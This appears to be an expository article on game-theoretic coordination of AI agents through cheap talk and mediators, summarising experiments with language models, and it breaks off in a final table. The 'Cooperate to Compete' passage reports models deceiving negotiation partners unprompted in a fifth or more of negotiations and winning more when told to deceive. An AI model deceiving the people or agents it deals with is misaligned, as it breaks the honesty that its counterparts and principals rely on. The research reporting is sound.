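# Trusted mediators and direct talk as ways to coordinate many AI agents

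## Games, private information and three kinds of mediator

Coordinating AI agents means getting several decision-makers with their own goals to choose actions that fit together. An agent here is usually an AI system that acts for a person or an organisation, such as a program that buys parts for a manufacturer and deals with its suppliers' programs. The agents can send each other messages before they act. They can also use a mediator, an outside party that communicates with them or acts for them by a rule it has fixed in advance. Economists and computer scientists study both methods with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

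### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent, all things considered, so it already includes any concern the agent has for fairness or for the other side's losses. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, points out that its dilemmas are dilemmas only if payoffs are read this way. In the basic case, every agent chooses once, without first seeing the others' choices. An agent may also choose at random, for example by taking one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The outcome for an agent is then measured by its average, or expected, payoff.

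In the best-known game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, an agent that cooperates loses 1 unit and the other agent gains 2. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it yields more than the alternative whatever the other agent does. An agent with a dominant action doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

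Most games have no dominant actions, and the standard tool for these is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ is the strategies of everyone else and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff, then in equilibrium $u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i'$. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes it as a possible steady state, in which each agent has correct beliefs about the others and responds to them as well as it can. Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise.

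In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, is 2 there and 4 under mutual cooperation, and both agents would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because the definition requires only that no agent can gain by departing alone. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz (2008) counts this among the concept's basic weaknesses, because a coalition (a group of agents that depart from the agreed behaviour together) may gain where no member could gain alone.

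The Stag Hunt looks similar but works quite differently. In this story from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can desert and catch a hare. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* puts the stag at 10 units, which the hunters share, and a hare at 3.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

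Here both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Everyone prefers the first. But a hunter who expects the other to go for the stag with probability $p$ gets $5p$ from the stag and a sure 3 from the hare, so the stag is worth it only if $p$ is above 0.6. At even odds it brings 2.5, and the hare wins. Game theorists say that hare is the risk-dominant choice. (A third equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability exactly 0.6, yields an average of 3 each and so improves on nothing.)

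The two games illustrate different problems that people tend to lump together as failures to cooperate. If an agent is certain that the other will cooperate, it does best to hunt the stag in the Stag Hunt, for 5 against 3, but to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for 3 against 2. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the Stag Hunt as calling for trust and assurance, and the Prisoner's Dilemma as dominated by incentives to defect regardless of what the other player does. Better information does not resolve this second problem, which is a conflict of interest. According to Tewolde and colleagues, neither direct talk nor recommended actions can resolve it, because defection stays dominant under both. When a game has several equilibria, however, the agents do lack information. Halpern observes that players in a game they play only once have no way of knowing which equilibrium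 the others have in mind.

Many practical cases mix the two. In their 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two owners who each choose whether their negotiating agent will communicate in free-form language or a structured protocol. If both choose language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the protocol, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each gets −2. Both owners want to match, but the first prefers language and the second prefers the protocol. Total welfare is 8 whichever format they match on. In another equilibrium, both owners randomise, so they mismatch slightly more than half the time and expected welfare falls to 11/6, or about 1.8.

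### Private information

So far every agent has known everyone's payoffs, which economists call complete information, but real agents rarely do. An agent's type is whatever it privately knows that affects payoffs, such as the highest price its owner would pay, how urgent a delivery is, or how much spare capacity it has. In the standard model, called a Bayesian game, the agents' types are first drawn at random from a probability distribution that all of them know. Each agent learns only its own type, and then they act. A strategy specifies an action for every type the agent might have. *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011) sets out the two-player version of this model.

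Private information can stop players from coordinating, as a small change to the Stag Hunt shows. Suppose the second hunter's hare is worth 6 with probability one half and 3 otherwise, and only that hunter knows which. When the hare is worth 6, hunting hare is dominant for the second hunter. The first hunter can therefore expect company at the stag with probability at most one half. It needs a probability of 0.6 to hunt stag, so it hunts hare. Half the time, the pair therefore miss a stag that both wanted. If the first hunter knew the second's type, they could take the stag in those cases, and the first hunter's expected payoff would rise from 3 to 4.

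Nobody in this example happens to have a reason to lie, since a hunter with the valuable hare gets 6 whatever the other one does. But anyone who gathers private information has to allow for agents that distort it. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) mentions drivers who try to mislead a navigation app to get better routes.

### Four ways to coordinate

Direct talk is the simplest arrangement. The agents exchange free, non-binding messages before acting, which economists call cheap talk. An agent can announce that it will hunt stag and then hunt hare, so the listener must judge for itself whether the announcement is believable. Talk between only two agents has a further limit. Vida and Forges note that both agents know every message exchanged, so neither can receive a hint that the other has not seen.

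A mediator can give such hints. The most limited kind asks the agents nothing. It draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent its own part. The agents are free to ignore it, so the mediator needs obedience, meaning that each agent follows its recommendation because doing so is in its own interest. A distribution for which obedience holds for every agent is a correlated equilibrium. For the two owners choosing a format, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator recommend language to both or the protocol to both, with equal probability. Each owner then has an expected payoff of 4, and an owner that disobeys gets −2 whichever format is drawn.

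The next kind of mediator listens first. Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, places the dividing line here: messages run one way in a correlated equilibrium, from the mediator to the agents, whereas a communication equilibrium also has the agents reporting their types. (A mediator that asks nothing may still know something about types. Milchtaich's example is the asking price of a farmer or trawler, about which recent weather is informative.) The order of events, in Vida and Forges' account, is as follows:

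1. Each agent learns its type.
2. Each agent sends the mediator a private report, true or false.
3. The mediator draws a combination of actions, with probabilities that depend on the reports.
4. It privately tells each agent its recommended action.
5. The agents choose their actions, as recommended or otherwise.

For this to work, reporting truthfully and following the recommendation must both be in each agent's own interest. When both conditions hold, the rule is a communication equilibrium. Agents give up privacy, because the mediator learns every agent's type, while a mediator that only recommends need not learn any. Kearns and colleagues study mediators that take reports from agents. They cite the clearinghouses that match doctors to hospital residencies as a leading example of the limits on these mediators' power, since participants can drop out and contract on their own or depart from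 the proposed match. They also distinguish "weak" mediators, to which agents can lie, from "strong" ones, which can verify an agent's type once it opts in. Neither kind can force an agent to take an action.

A delegation mediator can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz describes such a mediator as a reliable party that performs actions on the agents' behalf. It cannot force agents to use it, but an agent that delegates is committed to whatever the mediator's rule prescribes, and the rule can depend on who else has delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, so delegating is an equilibrium.

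| Arrangement | What passes to whom | What is binding | What the agents must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | Messages from agent to agent | Nothing | No outsider; each listener judges whether a message fits the sender's interest |
| Mediator that only recommends | A private recommendation to each agent, and nothing back | The mediator's rule for drawing recommendations; agents may disobey | That the mediator draws as announced and keeps each recommendation private |
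| Mediator that first collects reports | A private report from each agent, then a private recommendation to each | The mediator's rule for turning reports into recommendations; agents may lie or disobey | All of the above, and that the mediator neither leaks the reports nor puts them to other uses |
| Mediator that acts for agents | The right to move, from each agent that delegates | The mediator's rule, and each delegation once given; agents may decline to delegate | That the mediator sees correctly who has delegated and carries out the rule |

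Trust in the last column means trust that the mediator does what it announced. None of the four arrangements assumes good will between the agents. The rows can overlap in practice. For example, a service that asks cars for their destinations and then steers them would both collect reports and act.

### Orchestrators, dispute mediators and payments

Much agent software contains an orchestrator, a program or model that assigns work to other agents and gathers their results. Its designer typically controls all the agents and can give them one shared goal, so the orchestrator need not satisfy an equilibrium condition, which would require that no agent prefer to act differently. A mediator among self-interested agents must satisfy one. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem of cooperation as finding a socially beneficial equilibrium,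 and their mediator acts only for agents that agree to it. The same software can serve in either role. A scheduler that gives orders to one company's agents is an orchestrator, but it has to solve a mediator's problem once a second company's agents join and are free to refuse or misreport.

Mediators who settle divorces, strikes or wars often hear each side in private, as the listening kind of mediator does in game theory. But they work by persuasion and judgement, change course as talks go on, and aim for an agreement that the parties will sign. A mediator in game theory follows a rule that the agents can inspect beforehand, and it may produce only a set of actions that each agent finds worth taking, without any agreement between them.

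Madmon and Tennenholtz use "mediation" more broadly, to include platforms that ban certain tools or pay for certain choices. Those interventions change the available actions or the payoffs. The four arrangements in the table keep the original actions and payoffs, although delegation adds the action of handing over the move.

### Agents with different owners

This matters because AI agents increasingly answer to different principals, so no single principal can instruct them all. Madmon and Tennenholtz list financial trading, automated negotiation, online marketplaces and resource allocation among the areas where agents already act for separate stakeholders, and designers typically build each agent to serve its own stakeholder. Owners also cannot count on the models to cooperate on their own. Tewolde and colleagues told six language models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in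 one-shot dilemmas, and all but the oldest defected nearly every time.

Coordination can fail before the agents meet, when their owners choose them. In a stylised example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two owners choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second owner can add a price-lookup tool that raises efficiency but also shifts bargaining power toward that owner. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose the cheap model and the second owner adds the tool. Each gets 3.90, for a total welfare of 7.80. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23. Welfare is highest, at 8.47, with cheap models and no tool, but the second owner then gets 3.85, slightly less than in equilibrium, and has no reason to agree unless somebody makes up the difference.

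## What agents can achieve by talking directly

The easiest way for agents to try to prevent a coordination failure is to talk before they act. Economists have long disagreed about how much this helps. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that no one has a reason to tell the truth when lying carries no direct penalty and the assumption that talk will lead players to an efficient equilibrium. They think talk can matter even though a message doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, because the listener may act on it and the sender usually cares what the listener does.

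### When a listener should believe a message

Suppose a job applicant knows her own ability, and a firm has one demanding job and one easy one. An able applicant would be bored in the easy job, and a less able one would be overwhelmed in the demanding one. Either kind of applicant wants the firm to know the truth, so the firm can simply ask. Farrell and Rabin call a message such as "my ability is high" self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. If the demanding job pays so well that every applicant wants it, they will all claim high ability and the firm will learn nothing.

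Announcements about future actions raise a further problem, because the sender can still act differently. An announcement is self-committing if a sender who expects to be believed does best by carrying it out. Equivalently, the announced action and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium.

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing in the Stag Hunt, because a hunter who is sure of company does best to hunt stag. In the version of the game above, the sender has no reason to lie either, since a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a small change in the payoffs spoils this. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each, but a rabbit hunter whose rival has gone after the stag gets 8. A sender who plans to hunt rabbits now gains 1 by sending the other away, so it would announce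 "stag" in either case. Aumann concluded that the announcement is worthless. Farrell and Rabin see the force of this but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring both hunters to the stag. They make the same point about two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output. Each firm would like the other to accept even if it means to cheat, and yet experiments generally support the antitrust authorities' dislike of such conversations. (The firms' customers, of course, are worse off when the talk works.)

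A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not credible, for two reasons. The sender wants the other agent to cooperate even if the sender plans to defect, and the sender earns more by defecting whether or not the other agent believes the promise. Talk can change only what the agents expect of each other, so defecting remains the dominant action however long they talk. Cooperation can still follow a conversation if the agents' actual payoffs differ from those in the table, for example because they dislike breaking promises, or if the same agents will meet again and can respond later to what happens now.

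Even a believable message has no effect if the listener ignores everything the sender says. The sender then loses nothing by sending noise, and a listener who expects noise is right to ignore it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to lie, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That is a sensible account of how people listen, but it is an extra assumption that the definition of equilibrium does not include.

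### Disagreement and the coin toss

Talk works less well when the agents want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome to coordinate on. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk brings partial coordination in such games, but that even a small conflict prevents complete coordination when both sides behave symmetrically. Suppose the two owners choosing a message format announce formats simultaneously, adopt the announced format if they agree, and otherwise fall back on the randomised equilibrium, which is worth 11/12 to each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each owner announces its own favourite with probability 49/74, or about 0.66, and they agree about 45% of the time. Talk raises their expected combined welfare from 1.8 to 4.6, still far below the 8 they get when they choose the same format.

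More rounds of talk help. Farrell and Rabin report Rabin's result that, with enough rounds, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least what it would get in the *other* player's favourite Nash equilibrium. For the owners that means at least 3 each, which is what an owner gets by giving in to the other.

The owners can avoid the argument by tossing a coin, which they can do without a third party. Each names "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they name the same word, they use free-form language, and if they name different words, they use the protocol. If an owner picks its word at random, the two results are equally likely whatever the other owner says, so neither can bias the toss. Both then abide by the result because using the same format is an equilibrium. Each has an expected payoff of 4, the same as with the mediator that recommends a format at random.

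*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's (2024) graduate course at MIT gives a finer version. Each player names a whole number from 0 to 99, and they add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. If either player chooses at random, the result is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the players can also produce a 70/30 split or any other division into hundredths. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. The players must choose simultaneously, because an agent that sees the other's number first can pick the result. Farrell and Rabin doubted that people in an ordinary conversation would settle on such a fair procedure, since each would argue for their own favourite. Designers of software agents could write this lottery into the protocol, but the agents' owners would first have to agree to it.

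With complete information, a coin toss is also the most that talk between two agents can add. To see why, let $m$ be the full record of a conversation. Both agents have seen all of it. Any private randomising they did was independent to begin with, and it remains independent once $m$ is fixed. After $m$, therefore, each agent faces the original game against an opponent whose (possibly random) strategy it can predict, and it must choose a best response. So the two strategies $\sigma^m$ that follow $m$ form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Before the conversation, agent $i$'s expected payoff is

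$$\sum_m \Pr(m)\, u_i(\sigma^m),$$

a weighted average of Nash equilibrium payoffs. The same argument covers more than two agents if all their messages are public.

For the two owners, the Nash equilibrium payoffs are (5, 3), (3, 5) and (11/12, 11/12). Talk can produce any point in the triangle between them, so welfare cannot exceed 8. In the Stag Hunt, talk gives each agent between 3 and 5. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, so each agent averages 1 however much they talk. To get outside these limits, an agent needs a hint that the other has not seen, which a mediator can supply.

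### Talking about private information

When one agent knows something that the other doesn't, the question is how much of it the informed agent can convey. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard answer, in what economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model. In its simplest version, the sender knows a number $\theta$, called the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends one message, and the receiver chooses an action $a$. Their losses are

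$$\text{receiver: } (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{sender: } (a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The receiver wants the action to match the state, and the sender wants it higher by $b$, the sender's bias. For example, the sender could be a supplier's agent that knows how much stock a buyer needs but would like a somewhat larger order.

The sender cannot report the exact state credibly. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would report $\theta+b$. If the receiver subtracted something to allow for this, the sender would add that amount as well. It is tempting to conclude that nothing can get through, but, as Farrell and Rabin explain, this assumes that a message must have a precise meaning. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval contains the state. A small exaggeration is then impossible. The sender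 can only claim the next interval up, and that may be more exaggeration than it wants. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it.)

With two intervals, the sender reports whether the state is below or above a cutoff $x$. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, $x/2$ or $(1+x)/2$. A sender whose state is exactly $x$ must be indifferent between the two, so its ideal action, $x+b$, has to lie halfway between them:

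$$x+b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x=\tfrac{1}{2}-2b.$$

A single message can convey information only if the cutoff is above 0, which requires $b<1/4$. With more intervals, the same calculation shows that each is $4b$ longer than the one below it, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. Three intervals are possible only if $b<1/12$.

At $b=0.1$ the cutoff is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. Its expected loss is about 0.031. If it ignored the sender and always chose 1/2, its loss would be the variance of the state, 1/12, or about 0.083. The sender gains too, because its expected loss is always the receiver's plus $b^2$.

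At $b=0.3$ the formula puts the cutoff at −0.1, outside the range, so babbling is the only equilibrium. The receiver chooses 1/2 and has an expected loss of 1/12. The sender's expected loss is $1/12+0.09$, or about 0.173. If the sender could commit to telling the truth, both agents would do better, with the sender's loss falling to 0.09 and the receiver's to zero.

This holds for a single message. Longer conversations can convey more, because coin tosses between messages put the sender at risk. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Krishna and Morgan with $b=0.1$:

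1. The sender says whether the state is above 1/5.
2. If it is, the two sides hold a jointly controlled lottery, which lets the conversation continue with probability 5/9.
3. If the conversation continues, the sender says whether the state is above 2/5.

A sender whose state is just below 1/5 would like the receiver to believe the state is between 1/5 and 2/5. But if the sender claims its state is above 1/5 and loses the lottery, the receiver will believe only that the state is between 1/5 and 1 and will choose 0.6, which is much too high for the sender. This risk deters the sender from lying. The receiver's expected loss falls only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

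Conversations like this also extend the range of biases at which talk is informative. According to *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017), two-way talk with coin tosses can convey information for any $b$ up to $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.354. So at $b=0.3$, the receiver's loss is 1/12 if the sender can send only one message and the receiver can't reply. A pair willing to talk for longer can do somewhat better, and a mediator can do better still.

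This kind of bias is also a special case, in which the sender and receiver disagree along a single dimension. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells. The buyer can't trust a claim that both goods are excellent but can trust a claim about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about the order. If the values of the goods and the buyer's outside option are all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, learning which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the seller earns a little more on one good, it has a reason to recommend that one, and Wolitzky notes that it is unclear how well such equilibria survive small changes in the sender's preferences.

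### Experiments with language models

Language models learned from human writing, so they share a language, but whether they use it as the theory assumes has to be tested. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (October 2025) tested a minimal form of talk in a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four agents hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3. The players were four different models from 2024, and in one condition each could broadcast a single non-binding word before choosing. This raised the rate of cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. The agents quickly settled on the obvious word, "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds.

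This is about the most favourable game for talk. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the probability that all three others do so is above 0.3, which means about 0.67 for each of them if they choose independently, so agents that can't talk have good reason to be cautious. But a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, so no agent gains by falsely announcing "stag", and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. The channel was also not the only difference between the conditions, because the prompt in the talking condition told agents that their message should help them "coordinate with others", which is itself a hint about how to play.

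Madmoun and Lahlou got a less encouraging result in a public-goods game, where agents contribute tokens to a shared pot and can then pay to punish one another. When each contributed token returned only 0.4 to its contributor, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. They attribute the fall to agents who signalled cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment. However, the reported payoffs don't all fit the ten rounds they describe. In a variant with a larger return, full contribution should earn each agent 80 tokens a round, or 800 in total, but they report 480, the total for six rounds. If the groups that talked played fewer rounds, that could also explain some of the fall in payoffs.

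A much larger experiment followed in September 2026. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents each play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift or Harmony. They used four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and six cover stories. In half of the pairs, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round, and each saw the other's message only after writing its own. The main outcome was how often an agent changed its action between rounds, which talk reduced on average from 63.8% to 18.9%. Talk also raised payoffs in every game, for example from 3.38 to 4.37 points per round in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose from 42% to 72% of rounds.

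The Prisoner's Dilemma result does not contradict the dominance argument, since the agents met repeatedly and did not know when the game would end. But it isn't good evidence of strategic communication, because most of the average effect comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, that behaved very oddly without messages. 91.5% of the Qwen agents changed their action after every round, even in Harmony, where one action is dominant. The other two models were steadier without messages and gained much less from them. Falcon's payoff in the Stag Hunt rose only from 4.12 to 4.14. Lorè and colleagues also replayed Qwen's decisions with the partner's message replaced by irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue." Real messages reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and the irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4, so for this model a good part of the immediate effect came from the presence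 of extra text. How far these results apply to larger models is unknown.

### Agents that promise and then defect

No agent in these experiments had instructions to lie. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, June 2026) also used the four-player Stag Hunt, but replaced one agent with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. "Byzantine" is a computer-science term for components that fail in arbitrary or malicious ways. Each condition had 20 groups, and each group played five rounds.

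Catching a stag requires all four hunters, so the drop in group success from 77% to 0% with a single defector follows from the game's rules and isn't a finding about language models. The other three agents' responses are more informative. In the first round, 98% of them hunted stag. After seeing the betrayal, 43% still did in the second round and 38% in the fifth. Over all rounds they averaged 1.5 points a round, half of what they would have earned by ignoring every message and hunting hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting stag permanently and earned 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting it and earned 0.45.

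The experiment also varied which messages each agent could see. In the broadcast network every agent saw every message, in the ring each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages, and in the star one agent, the hub, saw every message while the others saw only the hub's. When the agents knew about the restrictions, even groups with no defector succeeded only 70% of the time in the broadcast network, 5% in the ring and 0% in the star. When they did not know, the rates were 100%, 100% and 80%. El Mir and colleagues conclude that awareness of hidden messages, rather than the loss of information, destroys cooperation.

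The prompts differed in other ways too, so they do not isolate that cause. Agents who knew of the restrictions were also told to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other agents' prompts omitted the number of players, and their game history omitted the past actions of anyone they couldn't see. Success still differed by 30 points in the broadcast network, where nothing was hidden in either condition, so the wording alone has a substantial effect.

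The researchers then put the defector into the star, either as the hub or as one of the outer agents. The table gives the results for the agents other than the defector.

| Network and defector | Share choosing stag | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, no defector | 89% | 8.0 |
| Broadcast, one defector | 50% | 1.5 |
| Star, no defector | 24% | 2.3 |
| Star, honest hub, outer agent defects | 28% | 2.2 |
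| Star, hub defects | 13% | 2.6 |

Most of the drop in cooperation in the star comes from the network and its prompt, since cooperation was much the same with an honest hub and a defector as with no defector. El Mir and colleagues instead interpret the drop as compounded damage. The agents also earned slightly more under a dishonest hub than under an honest one, because they gave up on a hopeless hunt sooner.

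The star results concern talk that passes through one participant, the hub, rather than through a mediator. Even the honest hub was a player with its own payoff, and it chose its own word and action each round. It had no announced rule and could not give different agents different recommendations, and nobody had a reason to trust it more than any other player.

Newer models deceive without being told to. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026), models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2 played a four-player conquest game similar to Risk, with private negotiations and non-binding deals. The agents kept about 70% of their agreements, compared with 65% for human players. Judging by their written reasoning, they also sent deceptive messages in 20% of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31%. Only one player can win, so talking cannot make everyone better off,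 but agents barred from negotiating won 12.3% of their games, compared with 22.2% when they could negotiate. Agents prompted to deceive when necessary won 32.7%.

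## Recommending actions: correlated equilibrium and its gains

Two agents who can only talk directly are limited to averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs. A mediator can take them beyond those averages because it can tell each agent something different. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea, and *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gave the definition that follows.

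### The obedience conditions

Let $\mu$ be the announced distribution over combinations of actions, $a_i$ the action that the mediator privately recommends to agent $i$, and $a_{-i}$ the actions it recommends to the others. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

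The bracket is what the agent loses by playing $b_i$ instead of $a_i$ when the others play $a_{-i}$. The agent doesn't know $a_{-i}$, but its own recommendation is evidence about what the others were told to play. If we divide the inequality by the total probability that the mediator recommends $a_i$, the weights become the agent's beliefs about the others' recommendations after hearing $a_i$. The condition then requires that disobeying brings no expected gain if everyone else obeys.

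A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each agent's action independently, so an agent learns nothing about the others' actions from its own recommendation. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so it also has a correlated equilibrium. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in $\mu$, so an average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Linear programming can find the one with the highest welfare, although large games need further methods.

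In Aumann's original version, the mediator did not have to mention actions. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a retrospective that borrows Aumann's title, recounts an example in which a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. It tells one player only whether the draw was A and the other only whether it was C, and each player then decides what to do. A mediator can replace such hints with recommendations by working out what each agent would do after its hint and recommending that action. An action that is best after each of several hints is still best for an agent that knows only that one of those hints applied, so the agent has no new reason to disobey. This argument shows that recommendations can reproduce one equilibrium of the original device, but it does not establish what other equilibria the two devices have, which turns out to matter.

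### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two agents meet at a bottleneck and each can yield or push on. Aumann used these payoffs:

| | Other yields | Other pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Push on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In two Nash equilibria, one agent pushes on and the other yields, and welfare is 9. In a third, each agent yields with probability 2/3 and gets 14/3 on average, so average welfare is 28/3, or about 9.33. The agents collide one time in nine in this equilibrium. If both yielded, welfare would be 12, but then either could gain 1 by pushing on.

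Suppose a mediator recommends actions to two agents. With probability 1/2, it tells both to yield. With probability 1/4, it tells the first to yield and the second to push on, and with probability 1/4, it tells them to do the reverse. It never tells both to push on.

- An agent that hears "push on" knows that the other has heard "yield". It gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying.
- An agent that hears "yield" infers that the other will yield with probability 2/3, since "both yield" accounts for 1/2 of the 3/4 probability of hearing that word. Obeying yields $\tfrac23\cdot 6+\tfrac13\cdot 2=14/3$, and pushing on yields $\tfrac23\cdot 7=14/3$, so there is nothing to gain by disobeying.

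Each agent expects 5.25, and welfare is 10.5. No other set of recommendations does better. Let $q$ be the probability that both hear "yield", and let $r$ and $s$ be the probabilities of the two unequal pairs. Obedience to "yield" requires $2r\ge q$ for one agent and $2s\ge q$ for the other, so $r+s\ge q$ and $q$ cannot exceed 1/2. Welfare is $12q+9(r+s)$, which is at most $9+3q$, or 10.5. (Aumann's own distribution puts 1/3 on each of the three pairs, for a welfare of 10.)

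At the optimum, an agent that hears "yield" is exactly indifferent between obeying and pushing on, which is risky to rely on. A designer can make obeying strictly better for a small loss in welfare. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the agent gets about 4.29 by obeying and 4 by pushing on, and welfare is still 10.2.

### Why the recommendations must be private

If the mediator announced the whole draw to both agents, "both yield" would fail, because each agent would know that the other was about to yield and would push on instead. Agents obey a public announcement only if the announced actions form a Nash equilibrium. Public recommendations therefore achieve no more than talk does, and welfare in Chicken is at most 28/3. A traffic light can work in public because "one goes, the other waits" is already an equilibrium. The extra welfare from private recommendations in Chicken comes from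 draws in which both agents yield, and each agent yields in those draws only because it thinks the other may have been told to push on.

Leaking both recommendations to one agent can destroy the gain. Suppose one agent secretly sees them and always plays the best reply to the other's. It pushes on three times out of four, and its expected payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75. The other agent's falls to 3.25, and welfare drops to 9. Even if the second agent finds out, it can do no better than keep obeying, because ignoring "yield" would now guarantee a collision.

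### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Recommendations change nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the obedience conditions prove it in one line. Write $C$ for cooperate and $D$ for defect, and use the payoffs given earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 otherwise). For an agent that hears "cooperate" and considers defecting, the condition is

$$\mu(C,C)\,(2-3)+\mu(C,D)\,(0-1)\;\ge\;0.$$

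Both brackets are −1, so both probabilities must be zero. The same condition for the other agent rules out $(D,C)$. So the mediator can only tell both agents to defect, which they would have done anyway. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008) state in *On the Value of Correlation* that, in any game, a correlated equilibrium gives probability zero to an action that another action strictly dominates.

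### How large the gains can be

Ashlagi and colleagues measure what recommendations are worth with two ratios:

$$\text{mediation value}=\frac{\text{best correlated welfare}}{\text{best Nash welfare}},\qquad \text{enforcement value}=\frac{\text{best possible welfare}}{\text{best correlated welfare}}.$$

The mediation value measures the gain from a mediator that can only recommend. The enforcement value measures the further gain from someone who could dictate the actions. Here are both ratios for four games. In the last game, three agents each choose between two servers. It comes from a shorter version of Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), posted under the same title.

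| Game | Best Nash | Best correlated | Best possible | Mediation value | Enforcement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
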